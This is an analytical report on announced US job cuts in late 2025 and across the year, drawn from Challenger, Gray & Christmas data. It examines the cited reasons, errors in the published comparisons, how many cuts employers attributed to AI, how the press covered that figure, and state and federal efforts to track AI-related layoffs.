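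Challenger's October table has a new category, Federal Cuts/Shutdown, with 8,983 cuts. The report does not separate jobs lost because of the shutdown from other federal cuts.

The payroll company ADP, by contrast, estimated that private employers added 42,000 jobs in October, after two months of decline, although the information industry lost 17,000 and professional and business services lost 15,000. ADP estimates the net change in jobs, while Challenger counts announced cuts and leaves out most of the hiring that offsets them. The two results are compatible, particularly if many of the cuts had already happened or were still months away.

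Challenger also counts hiring plans. Employers announced 488,077 planned hires from January through October 2025, the fewest for that period since 2011. Of these, 372,520 were seasonal jobs, the lowest number since the firm began tracking them in 2012.

The count of seasonal hiring plans depends heavily on which companies publish a number. UPS announced 125,000 seasonal hires in 2024 but does not appear in the 2025 list, and its absence accounts for more than two-fifths of the drop from the 2024 seasonal total. UPS did tell investors that automation would reduce its need for seasonal workers, but its absence from the list does not mean it planned to hire nobody.

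A week before Challenger released its report, Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve chair, said that a significant number of companies were announcing little hiring or "actually doing layoffs", and that the Fed was watching this "very carefully". The Fed had just cut interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point, citing "downside risks" to employment. Powell spoke the day after UPS published its results and may have had in mind some of the same announcements that Challenger counted, so his remarks are weak as independent confirmation of its figure.

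John Challenger said that cuts as large as October's signaled "a real shift in direction". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that layoffs had reached levels typical of recessions while the economy still appeared steady, though economists warned that this could change quickly. CME Group cautioned that employers might carry out the announced cuts much later, or never.

Employers announced more cuts in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of the recession years 2008 and 2009, largely because of the federal cuts earlier in the year. The ten-month total was 1,032,033 in 2009 and about 876,000 in 2008. The 2008 figure comes from adding Challenger's quarterly figures to the October total. Without the 293,753 cuts under DOGE Actions, the 2025 total would have been about 806,000, lower than in 2008 or 2009.

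## November and December 2025, when the total reached 1.17 million and then 1.21 million

US employers announced 71,321 job cuts in November 2025, bringing the total since January to 1,170,821. They announced another 35,553 in December, bringing the total for the year to 1,206,374, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026).

November's total was less than half of October's 153,074 but 24% higher than November 2024's 57,727. Telecommunications companies announced 15,139 of the cuts, their most since April 2020. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *November Cuts Fall From October; Up 24% From November 2024* (2025) attributes these mainly to the phone company Verizon. In *Internal announcement from Verizon CEO Dan Schulman* (2025), Schulman told employees on November 20 that the company would cut more than 13,000 of them, starting that day.

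Verizon's cuts account for the whole increase from a year earlier. Telecommunications companies had announced only 51 cuts in November 2024. Excluding that industry, the November total fell by 3%, from 57,676 in 2024 to 56,182 in 2025.

Challenger seems to have assigned the Verizon cuts to New York, where the company is based, although Schulman wrote that the reductions would affect the whole organization. New York had 19,756 cuts in November, more than any other state.

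The reason Challenger recorded for Verizon's cuts is less clear. Schulman complained that the company's cost structure limited what it could invest in customers, but Cost-Cutting accounted for only 3,132 cuts that month, so most of Verizon's must be in another category. The most likely one is Restructuring, the leading reason with 20,217 cuts. In October, Challenger had probably put most of the UPS cuts under Cost-Cutting, so two large companies that both wanted lower costs may appear under different reasons.

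Schulman also promised to reduce Verizon's spending on outsourced and other outside labor, without giving a number of jobs. Any resulting job losses would enter the count only if Verizon's suppliers announced them. Service companies, such as cleaning, staffing and outsourcing firms, announced 74,796 cuts in 2025, up 68% from 2024. Andy Challenger thought this was because companies under pressure generally cut vendors before their own staff.

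Technology companies announced 12,377 job cuts in November, and food companies announced 6,708, mainly in beef. Nebraska's total for the month was exactly 3,200, which appears to come from the closing of a single meat plant.

US employers announced 71,321 job cuts in November 2025. Andy Challenger called the fall from October a positive sign, but added that November cuts had exceeded 70,000 in only two other years since the financial crisis, 2008 and 2022.

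Employers announced 35,553 cuts in December 2025, the fewest in any month since July 2024. Much of this was seasonal, as the total was close to the 38,792 cuts announced in December 2024 and the 34,817 in December 2023. Technology companies announced only 909. Service companies announced the most, with 5,707, or 16% of the month's total, as CME Group noted.

Employers announced 259,948 job cuts in the fourth quarter, 59% of them in October. Challenger called this the highest fourth-quarter total since 2008, but that ranking depends on how many of UPS's 48,000 cuts are counted. Without the 34,000 that UPS had disclosed by April, the total would be about 226,000, slightly above the 222,493 of the fourth quarter of 2020. Without all 48,000, it would be about 212,000, below the 2020 figure.

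### The reasons for the year

The table lists every reason that Challenger used in 2025, from the largest to the smallest.

| Cited reason | November | December | All of 2025 | Share of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE Actions | 0 | 0 | 293,753 | 24.4% |
| Market/Economic Conditions | 15,755 | 8,120 | 253,206 | 21.0% |
| Closing | 17,140 | 12,949 | 191,480 | 15.9% |
| Restructuring | 20,217 | 5,356 | 133,611 | 11.1% |
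| Cost-Cutting | 3,132 | 975 | 81,392 | 6.7% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 6,280 | 142 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| Bankruptcy | 223 | 70 | 38,883 | 3.2% |
| Acquisition/Merger | 3,847 | 4,427 | 25,622 | 2.1% |
| No Reason Provided | 0 | 0 | 21,918 | 1.8% |
| DOGE Downstream Impact | 0 | 0 | 20,976 | 1.7% |
| Technological Update (possibly AI) | 0 | 0 | 20,219 | 1.7% |
| Contract Loss | 925 | 2,167 | 16,797 | 1.4% |
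| Demand Downturn | 937 | 164 | 9,802 | 0.8% |
| Federal Cuts/Shutdown | 75 | 0 | 9,058 | 0.8% |
| Tariffs | 2,061 | 0 | 7,908 | 0.7% |
| EV Tax Credit Expiration | 0 | 109 | 7,648 | 0.6% |
| Financial Loss | 160 | 0 | 7,524 | 0.6% |
| Relocation (Domestic) | 154 | 834 | 4,847 | 0.4% |
| Consolidation | 80 | 44 | 1,590 | 0.1% |
| Labor Dispute | 0 | 0 | 1,389 | 0.1% |
| Voluntary Severance/Buyouts | 250 | 0 | 1,295 | 0.1% |
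| Natural Disaster | 65 | 0 | 935 | 0.1% |
| COVID Recovery | 0 | 0 | 705 | 0.1% |
| Plant Upgrades | 0 | 0 | 512 | under 0.1% |
| Outsourcing Operations to Another US Company | 0 | 196 | 272 | under 0.1% |
| Government Regulations | 0 | 0 | 140 | under 0.1% |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 0 | 36 | under 0.1% |
| Relocation (International) | 20 | 0 | 20 | under 0.1% |
| Total | 71,321 | 35,553 | 1,206,374 | 100% |

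DOGE Actions remained the leading reason for the year. The next three categories (Market/Economic Conditions, Closing, and Restructuring) together account for 48% of the cuts but give little information about why employers made them.

October accounted for 62% of the year's cuts under Cost-Cutting, mostly because of UPS. Without October, Cost-Cutting would have had 30,955 cuts and ranked below Bankruptcy.

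### The highest total since 2020

Challenger's claim that 2025 had the most job cuts since 2020 is correct both through November and for the full year. Employers announced 2,227,725 cuts through November 2020 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *November 2020 Job Cuts Report*, 2020) and another 77,030 that December, bringing the year's total to 2,304,755, the highest annual total on record (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Final Job Cuts Report for 2020*, 2021). The 2025 total was 53% of the 2020 total through November and 52% for the full year.

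The job cuts of 2020 and 2025 were not much alike. In the second quarter of 2020 alone, employers announced 1,238,364 cuts, more than in all of 2025. By the end of October 2020, entertainment and leisure companies had announced 845,954 cuts, and employers across all industries had attributed 1,099,726 cuts to COVID, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2020 October Job Cuts Report* (2020).

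"Highest since 2020" is also a modest claim, because it compares 2025 only with the years 2021 through 2024, two of which had fewer than 400,000 cuts. Apart from 2020, no year since 2009 had as many cuts as 2025. From 2010 through 2019, employers announced an average of about 533,000 cuts a year and never more than 606,082.

The 2025 total ranks seventh for announced job cuts among the 37 years since 1989. The year had ranked fifth through November, but fell behind 2003 and 2008 once December cuts were included. Employers announced about 93,000 cuts in December 2003 and 166,348 in December 2008 (Moeller 2009, *Challenger Layoffs Remained High*).

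These rankings are not adjusted for growth in the workforce, so the table below shows each year's cuts as a share of average payroll employment. The older employment figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employees on nonfarm payrolls by major industry sector, 1962 to date*. The 2020 figure is an average of the bureau's monthly estimates, and the 2025 figure is its published annual average.

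| Year | Announced cuts | Rank by cuts | Average payroll employment | Cuts as a share of employment | Rank by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,304,755 | 1 | 142.2 million | 1.62% | 1 |
| 2001 | 1,956,876 | 2 | 131.8 million | 1.48% | 2 |
| 2002 | 1,466,823 | 3 | 130.3 million | 1.13% | 3 |
| 2009 | 1,288,030 | 4 | 130.8 million | 0.98% | 4 |
| 2003 | 1,236,426 | 5 | 130.0 million | 0.95% | 5 |
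| 2008 | 1,223,993 | 6 | 136.8 million | 0.89% | 6 |
| 2025 | 1,206,374 | 7 | 158.5 million | 0.76% | 9 |
| 2005 | 1,072,054 | 8 | 133.7 million | 0.80% | 7 |
| 2004 | 1,039,735 | 9 | 131.4 million | 0.79% | 8 |

By this measure 2025 drops to ninth, behind 2004 and 2005, when the economy was growing. The ranking is fairly secure, because 2025 would tie with 2004 only if its payrolls were almost 4% smaller than the official estimate.

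The gap between 2020 and 2001 narrows too. Part of the remaining gap is due to the collapse of employment in spring 2020, which made the workforce smaller and the share larger. The 2020 cuts equal 1.51% of the 152.3 million jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated for February 2020, before the collapse, which is just above the 2001 share.

Fortune (2026) described 2025 as "neck-and-neck" with 2008. That is true of the number of cuts, which differed by 1.4%, but as a share of employment the 2025 cuts were 15% lower. Employers would have had to announce about 1.42 million cuts in 2025 to match the 2008 rate. Compared with 2009, the 2025 cuts were 6% lower in number and 23% lower as a share of employment.

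The adjustment does not undermine the claim about 2020. In every other year after 2009, announced cuts amounted to less than 0.5% of payroll employment. The percentages serve only to compare announcements across years and are not layoff rates.

### Errors in the published comparisons

Three times in its October and November reports, Challenger mistakenly gave a full-year total as the total for only part of that year.

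| Challenger report | Comparison as first published | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,304,755 cuts through October 2020 | 2,162,928 |
| November 2025 | 761,358 cuts through November 2024, for a rise of 54% | 722,566, for a rise of 62% |
| November 2025 | 1,956,876 cuts through November 2001 | 1,795,292 |

The error about 2024 mattered most because it affected the headline growth rate. The figure of 761,358 included the 38,792 cuts of December 2024, so Challenger was comparing eleven months of 2025 with all twelve of 2024. The correct figure, 722,566, was in the same document, at the bottom of the table of cuts by industry.

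Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025) may explain the wrong number. It correctly reported a 65% rise from the first ten months of 2024, then added that the 2025 total was 44% above the 761,358 cuts "announced in all of 2024". Someone may have updated the second comparison for November without saying that it was with the full year.

Fortune (2025), Quartz (2025), CBS News' *Employers have cut 1.1 million jobs this year* (2025) and Fox Business' *US layoffs soar past 1.1M in 2025, highest level since the pandemic* (2025) quickly repeated the figure of 54%, but CME Group used 722,566. Quartz also wrote that 1.17 million people "have lost their jobs", which treats every announced cut as a completed dismissal.

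Challenger changed the percentage in the online version of the November report. It also put a correction notice in the PDF of its year-end report, published on January 8, 2026. The web version of the year-end report, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* (2026), has no such notice, so many readers could have missed the correction.

The increase in announced job cuts over 2024 shrank from 62% through November to 58% for the full year, because employers announced fewer cuts in December 2025 than in December 2024. The uncorrected November figure of 54% makes 2025 look less severe than it was. Compared with the full-year 58%, it also makes job cuts appear to have accelerated at the end of the year.

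Blumenfeld's corrected November report still incorrectly lists 1,956,876 cuts through November 2001, the figure Fox Business had repeated. CBS News' *Pink Slip Blizzard* (2002) reports that employers announced 161,584 of those cuts in December, which leaves 1,795,292 for the first eleven months.

For October 2020, the firm's own report from that year gives 2,162,928, just 24 more than CME Group's figure.

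These corrections don't change the order of the years. The year 2020 still ranks first and 2001 second, and 2025 still has the highest total since 2020.

### The total without government jobs

Government cuts account for much of the rise from 2024. They increased from 38,161 through November 2024 to 308,091 through November 2025. Cuts outside government rose 26% over the same period, from 684,405 to 862,730, compared with 62% when government is included. For the full year, cuts outside government rose 24%, from 722,983 to 898,207.

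Government therefore accounted for about 61% of the full-year increase, and companies and nonprofits for the other 39%. The increase at companies and nonprofits is a better guide to the economy outside government than the total increase.

Even without the federal cuts, companies and nonprofits announced more job cuts in 2025 than all employers, including government, did in any other year since 2009 except 2020. This would still be true if Challenger had left out all 48,000 UPS cuts in October.

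The 48,000 UPS cuts affect the growth rate. Cuts outside government were up only 13% through September, but 26% through October. Without the UPS cuts, the increase through November would be 19%.

The industry totals for the full year show an uneven pattern.

| Industry | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 38,375 | 308,167 | +269,792 |
| Warehousing | 22,874 | 95,317 | +72,443 |
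| Retail | 41,686 | 92,989 | +51,303 |
| Services | 44,433 | 74,796 | +30,363 |
| Telecommunications | 10,584 | 38,211 | +27,627 |
| Nonprofit | 5,640 | 28,729 | +23,089 |
| Technology | 133,988 | 154,445 | +20,457 |
| Automotive | 48,219 | 32,201 | −16,018 |
| Aerospace and defense | 29,643 | 4,225 | −25,418 |
| All other industries | 385,916 | 377,294 | −8,622 |
| Total | 761,358 | 1,206,374 | +445,016 |

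Of the 29 industries outside government, 15 had more cuts than in 2024 and 14 had fewer. Warehousing and retail together accounted for 71% of the net increase outside government. The rise therefore came more from a few large companies and many store closings than from a general increase across the economy. Car makers, hospitals, builders and schools announced fewer cuts than in 2024.

### Announced hiring

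Employers announced plans to hire 507,647 people in 2025, down 34% from 769,953 in 2024. That was the lowest total since 2010, when they announced plans to hire 402,608.

Seasonal jobs account for the entire decline in hiring plans. Employers announced 372,520 seasonal hires in 2025, down from 660,150 the year before. All other hiring plans rose 23%, from 109,803 to 135,127. Without the 9,628 recalled federal workers whom Challenger listed as planned hires, they still rose 14%.

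Four companies account for almost all of the drop in announced seasonal hiring. UPS, the department store Macy's and the discount chain Burlington announced a combined 181,000 seasonal jobs in 2024 but are missing from the 2025 list. The retailer Target went from 100,000 to 4,200, such a steep fall that the two figures may not measure the same thing. Because so much of the drop comes from missing or doubtful numbers, the 34% decline is weak evidence of how much hiring fell.

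Amazon's 250,000 seasonal jobs made up 49% of all the hiring employers announced in 2025. The company also announced 250,000 seasonal jobs in each of the two previous years.

The industry figures for hiring are even harder to compare, because Challenger appears to have moved Amazon from retail to technology. In 2024 it recorded 16,207 planned hires in technology, too few to include Amazon's, and 536,600 in retail. In 2025 it recorded 258,599 in technology and 112,873 in retail.

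Counting Amazon outside retail makes the decline in retail hiring look much worse than it was. CME Group reported that retailers' hiring plans for September and October fell from 534,450 in 2024 to 112,455 in 2025, the lowest for those months since 2009. That is a drop of 79%, but it would be 32% if Amazon were still counted in retail. If Challenger reclassified Amazon's job cuts in the same way, the 2025 figures also overstate the rise in technology cuts and understate the rise in retail cuts.

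## What share of the 2025 cuts employers attributed to AI

Employers attributed 54,836 of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to artificial intelligence, or 4.5% of the year's 1,206,374. Through November, the figure was 54,694 out of 1,170,821, or 4.7%. The share fell because employers attributed only 142 of December's 35,553 cuts to AI.

Both percentages use a total that includes many federal cuts, so they understate AI's role in companies' cuts. Leaving out government jobs raises the full-year share to 6.1%. With government jobs included, adding the 20,219 cuts under Technological Update, which Challenger labels "possibly AI", raises the share to 6.2%.

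| Measure | Cuts attributed to AI | Total cuts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, January–November | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| AI, full year | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| AI, full year, without government jobs | 54,836 | 898,207 | 6.1% |
| AI and Technological Update, full year | 75,055 | 1,206,374 | 6.2% |
| AI and Technological Update, full year, without government jobs | 75,055 | 898,207 | 8.4% |

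The rows without government jobs assume that no government employer cited AI or new technology.

About 51,000 of the AI cuts were in technology, according to CBS News' *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees* (2026). That is a third of all the cuts technology companies announced. Outside technology and government, employers attributed about 0.5% of their cuts to AI.

The 2025 figure was still more than 12 times the 2023 figure, according to CBS News. Since Challenger has recorded 71,825 AI cuts in the three years it has used the category, this implies roughly 4,400 in 2023 and 12,600 in 2024, or 0.6% and 1.7% of all announced cuts in those years.

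### When employers named AI

Employers attributed 75 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2025, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs, and then 10,300 in July.

| Period | AI cuts | All cuts | AI share of the period | Share of the year's AI cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 75 | 744,308 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| July | 10,300 | 62,075 | 16.6% | 18.8% |
| August | 0 | 85,979 | 0% | 0% |
| September | 7,000 | 54,064 | 12.9% | 12.8% |
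| October | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20.3% | 56.6% |
| November | 6,280 | 71,321 | 8.8% | 11.5% |
| December | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Total | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% | 100% |

The July and August figures are differences between Challenger's published year-to-date totals. The September figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025).

From July to December, employers attributed 11.9% of their cuts to AI, so the annual average of 4.5% describes neither half of the year well. The monthly figures also varied widely, dropping to zero in August and almost to zero in December, while October accounted for more than half of the year's AI-attributed cuts. Without October, the AI share for the year would be 2.3%. A pattern like this usually means that a few large announcements make up most of a category.

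### The employers behind the large months

Challenger does not publish a list of the employers in its AI category, but some of the monthly figures match announcements that companies made at the time.

In July, Microsoft announced about 9,000 cuts and Recruit Holdings, which owns the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor, announced about 1,300. The total of about 10,300 matches Challenger's AI figure for the month. Recruit told HR Dive that its cuts were linked to "building a better job seeker and employer experience using AI".

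Microsoft's layoffs are less clearly linked to AI. Burleigh (2026), in *Despite promises that AI will create more jobs*, noted that Microsoft's chief executive had said AI wrote 20% to 30% of the company's code, and that the company was spending $80 billion on AI infrastructure. Neither is a statement that AI caused the layoffs. If Challenger counted the 9,000 cuts under AI, it used the category more broadly than its usual wording, "explicitly attributed", suggests.

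September's total of exactly 7,000 also looks like the sum of one or two round numbers. The software company Salesforce said that AI had helped it eliminate 4,000 customer support jobs. If Challenger counted those cuts in September, they would account for more than half of the total and leave 3,000 unexplained.

Amazon was almost certainly the largest source of the October cuts attributed to AI. Technology companies announced 33,281 cuts that month. Only about 4,000 of the year's AI cuts were outside technology, so at least 27,000 of October's technology cuts must have been attributed to AI, leaving roughly 6,000 for all other reasons. Amazon's 14,000 cuts are too many to fit in that remainder, and Challenger can't have counted them under retail, because retailers announced only 2,431 cuts in October.

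It is less certain whether Challenger counted the 14,000 cuts Amazon announced or the 30,000 Reuters had reported it was planning. The higher number fits the October total better. According to Blumenfeld, 39 of the cuts attributed to AI that month were at a telehealth company in California, and the rest total exactly 31,000. Counting Amazon at 30,000 would leave 1,000 for all other employers, while counting it at 14,000 would leave 17,000. Press coverage names no other American company that blamed AI for cuts on that scale in October. The education company Chegg blamed AI when it cut 45% of its staff that month, but it is far smaller.

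Amazon announced 16,000 more cuts in January 2026, which brought its total to 30,000. If Challenger had already counted 30,000 in October, it included cuts that Amazon had not yet announced. In that case, counting only the 14,000 announced by then would lower the AI total for 2025 to 38,836, or 3.3% of all cuts.

In November, the computer maker HP said it expected to cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs worldwide by the end of its 2028 fiscal year, as part of a plan to raise productivity with AI. When Caterpillar announced a range of job cuts in 2015, Challenger seems to have counted the highest number. If it did the same for HP, the company accounts for 6,000 of the 6,280 cuts attributed to AI in November.

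If these matches are right, Amazon, Microsoft and HP account for about 45,000 of the year's AI cuts, or 82%, and the 4.5% figure depends mostly on how Challenger interpreted three announcements.

Office of Rep. Foushee's *Congressional Report into AI's Impact on American Jobs (2025)* (2025), a summary from December 2025, puts the figure of 54,694 above a list of companies whose layoffs it links to AI. The cuts on the list add up to about 120,000, more than twice that figure. They include 48,000 at UPS and more than 13,000 at Verizon, neither of which can be in Challenger's AI category, because each exceeds the AI total for its month. The list also includes about 600 people whom Meta cut from its AI unit and about 200 AI workers at Google, but the fact that they worked on AI is not evidence that AI replaced them.

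### How the press reported the figure

On December 10, 2025, BenefitsPRO (2025) correctly described the share as less than 5% of the year's cuts. The number became much better known later that month, when CNBC reported that AI was responsible for nearly 55,000 layoffs. Several articles repeated the CNBC story, including Communicate Online's *AI was directly behind 55,000 layoffs in 2025* (2025). Its headline presents a reason that employers gave as an established cause, and announced cuts as completed layoffs.

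Telecomlive's *AI layoffs in 2025 crossed 50,000* (2025) puts the number of cuts attributed to AI at 54,883, citing Challenger via CNBC. This figure matches neither Challenger's total through November nor its full-year total, and is probably a copying error. The difference is too small to affect the share.

Gizmodo's *AI Gets the Blame for 55,000 Layoffs in 2025* (2025) makes a more serious mistake. It gives a total of about 1.1 million cuts but describes 55,000 as "less than 1%" of all job losses, when it is 5% of that total. The phrase would be accurate for actual layoffs across the economy, which exceed a million a month, but the article doesn't make that comparison.

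Some earlier news reports had exaggerated the role of AI. Allwork.Space (2025) reported that 49% of July's cuts were related to AI and technological updates. It seems to have divided the year-to-date total for both categories, 30,594, by the cuts for July alone. AI's share that month was 17%, and Technological Update could have added very little. CBS News' *AI is leading to thousands of job losses, report finds* (2025) said that Challenger listed AI among the top five factors in that year's job losses, but AI ranked tenth in the July report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

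### The case that the figure is too high

Companies have a motive to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The research firm Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that doing so "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or excessive hiring. It suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*).

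Oxford Economics did not estimate how many of the cuts companies had relabeled. Its main evidence was a test of whether AI was replacing workers at all. The firm reasoned that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster, but generally it was not. It also acknowledged that new technologies can take years to raise productivity.

Looking for AI's effect in national productivity data is a reasonable way to test claims of mass replacement, but it can't show whether employers were honest about the 54,836 cuts in Challenger's count that they attributed to AI. Those cuts equal about 0.03% of US payroll jobs, so the effect would be too small to see in the national data even if AI had taken over all of that work with no loss of output.

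Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune that companies blame AI in their headlines but say in the announcements themselves only that they expect AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping," he said. HP's plan fits this description, since it stretches to 2028 and depends on productivity gains still to come.

Challenger's method does not separate work that AI has taken over from work that a company hopes it will take over. Blumenfeld reported that in 2026 the firm classified a 7% staff reduction at the payments company Visa as AI-related because Visa attributed it to an efficiency drive in which AI "would reshape work". If a company dismisses workers because it expects software to replace them, AI is a reason for the decision even if the software doesn't work as well as expected. The payments company Klarna slowed its AI-related cuts after concluding that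 they had gone too far. Cappelli's point is therefore a stronger objection to using the figure to measure what AI can do than to using it to measure why companies cut jobs.

Fabian Stephany of the Oxford Internet Institute told CNBC that firms that did well in the pandemic had "significantly overhired" and that the layoffs were partly a "market clearance", Communicate Online reported. He said companies may use AI "as the scapegoat" instead of admitting that they miscalculated, according to TV360 Nigeria.

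The industry figures partly support his view. Technology companies grew quickly during the pandemic, and they announced more than 90% of the AI cuts. Challenger attributes the industry's job losses to over-hiring as well as AI. Technology companies announced 20,457 more cuts in 2025 than in 2024, but their AI cuts rose by at least 38,000, so their cuts for all other reasons fell by about 18,000 or more.

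Relabeling would produce this pattern. The same pattern would appear if the correction after the pandemic were ending just as AI began to displace people, so the totals don't show which explanation is right.

### Amazon's changing explanations

Amazon is a useful test of these arguments because it gave several explanations for the same 14,000 cuts and probably accounts for much of the AI total.

In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that AI agents would change how the company worked. CBS News reported that he expected Amazon to need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds over the next few years. He did not link this forecast to any particular layoff.

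Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts on October 28. TechRepublic's *Amazon Cuts 14,000 Corporate Jobs, Citing AI as 'Most Transformative Technology'* treated AI as the company's stated reason. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025) also mentioned the June forecast but gave equal weight to Jassy's campaign against bureaucracy.

Within days, Jassy told investors that the decision was "not even really AI driven, not right now at least", Gizmodo reported. In a November 1 headline on its *Layoffs* page, Fortune summarized his explanation as "It's culture" and reported that he also denied that the aim was to cut costs. When Amazon announced the next 16,000 cuts in January, its memo to employees did not explicitly mention the company's use of AI.

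Amazon's 14,000 job cuts were about 4% of its corporate staff. Its workforce had doubled during the pandemic, and Fortune (2025) took the cuts as a sign that the company was still trying to reach the right size.

Jassy's denial came before Challenger published its October figures on November 6, yet the firm appears to have kept the cuts under AI. Moving them to another category would have a large effect:

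| Treatment of Amazon's October cuts | AI cuts in 2025 | Share of all 2025 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Under AI, as Challenger appears to have filed them | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| Under another reason, if Challenger entered 14,000 | 40,836 | 3.4% |
| Under another reason, if Challenger entered 30,000 | 24,836 | 2.1% |

Jassy's later account may not be the true one. A company that sells AI services has reasons to praise the technology to investors, but it also has reasons not to tell its remaining employees that software is replacing them. His phrase "not right now" does not rule out that AI influenced the plan.

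Still, Amazon is a poor example of AI washing, because its chief executive publicly declined to blame AI for the cuts. The AI label seems to have come from combining a June forecast with the October cuts. Challenger's figure can therefore be too high even when an employer isn't trying to mislead anyone.

### The case that the figure is too low

In July 2025, when Challenger had counted 75 job cuts attributed to AI, it suspected that it was missing some. It had recorded about 20,000 technology-related cuts in the first half of the year and thought that AI had caused some of those listed under "Technological Update."

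Challenger's Technological Update category includes cuts where a company alludes to AI without directly linking the cuts to it. Blumenfeld described an example from July 2026, when the Montefiore hospital system in New York eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting new software. The nurses' union said that AI was replacing its members, and the hospital called that misleading. The software's maker advertises AI features, but the hospital did not make clear which product it used, so Challenger classified the cuts under Technological Update.

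Technological Update reached 20,219 cuts by the end of July 2025 and stayed there through December, while AI rose from 75 to 54,836. Employers probably didn't stop citing other kinds of new technology altogether. Either they began to name AI openly, or Challenger began to classify similar announcements differently after raising the problem itself. Andy Challenger favors the first explanation. He said in 2026 that naming AI can win over investors but put off employees, and that companies had swung "from hedging to aggressively citing it".

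Counting every Technological Update cut as AI gives the 6.2% share, which is the upper limit for this argument and may still be too high. The category's total is very close to the 20,000 operational cuts that UPS disclosed in April, which were partly related to automation. If UPS accounts for most of the category, adding it to AI would mean counting cuts that the company blamed mainly on its decision to handle fewer Amazon packages.

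Challenger may also have counted some AI cuts under headings unrelated to technology. The software company Workday announced about 1,750 cuts in February 2025, and CBS News lists it among the companies that cited AI. Challenger cannot have counted those cuts under AI, because it attributed only 75 to AI in the first half of the year. That decision is defensible. Workday's chief executive wrote about growing demand for AI and the need to "better align our resources", which describes moving money toward AI products. He did not say that AI would do the work of the people who left.

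EMARKETER's *Amazon cuts thousands of jobs as AI drives restructuring across tech* (2025) found that Accenture and Salesforce explicitly named AI when they made cuts, but that most companies said they wanted a leaner, flatter organization. Some of those companies may have had AI in mind. Challenger's three broadest headings, Market/Economic Conditions, Restructuring and Cost-Cutting, contain 468,209 cuts in total. If AI caused about a tenth of those cuts and all of the cuts under Technological Update, the AI share for 2025 would reach 10%. The published share could therefore double without widespread concealment, though nobody has shown that the hidden portion is that large.

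Jobs that employers never fill are a bigger gap in Challenger's count, which cannot include vacancies that a company quietly lets lapse once AI can do the work. Several people who study the labor market think AI has affected hiring more than layoffs. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the data company Revelio Labs, told CBS News the same, and also called AI "a little bit of a front and an excuse" for companies that wanted to close departments.

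Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that data on young workers in the fields most exposed to AI were "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs". But she said some of the slowdown may have started before the main generative AI models came out (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026).

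Figures from technology companies are consistent with this. Burleigh cited data from the pay-software company Pave showing that workers aged 21 to 25 fell from 15% of staff at large public technology firms in January 2023 to 6.8% in August 2025. In Challenger's hiring table, technology companies' planned hires fell from 16,207 in 2024 to about 8,600 in 2025, excluding Amazon's 250,000 seasonal jobs. But companies that overhired would also stop recruiting, so these numbers don't measure how many jobs went unfilled because of AI.

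### Attempts to get better evidence

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers directly whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to their job cuts, by adding a checkbox to its form for WARN notices of mass layoffs. Employers that check the box must name the technology. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed the change that January (Bloomberg Tax, *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025).

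None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in roughly the first year attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review (2026). Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, suggested that AI might not be driving the layoffs or that employers might not be reporting their reasons accurately. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer she interviewed, blamed the form, saying "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

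The result is less surprising if a handful of employers accounted for most of the AI cuts nationally, because a group of 160 companies in one state might include very few of those employers. Amazon, however, made nearly 700 of its October cuts in New York City. If it filed a notice for them, as a layoff of that size would normally require, it did not check the box. That would be consistent with Jassy's later account but not with Challenger's apparent decision to count the cuts as AI.

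New York's legislature passed a broader bill in 2026, the AI Labor Information Act. It would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut or added, and how many jobs it had created. They would also have to report positions they chose not to refill because of AI, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Lawmakers were still urging Hochul to act on the bill in early September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

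Two other states have changed their rules for layoff notices. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose whether cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. California's governor signed a similar law on September 30, which applies from July 2027. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) explains that the law leaves the existing notice period, size thresholds and penalties unchanged. California must also publish a quarterly summary of the job losses that employers report under the law, according to Giella.

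The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced on November 5, 2025, would address the largest gap in Challenger's count. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). MeriTalk noted that the reports would be quarterly and would also cover unfilled positions, hiring and retraining.

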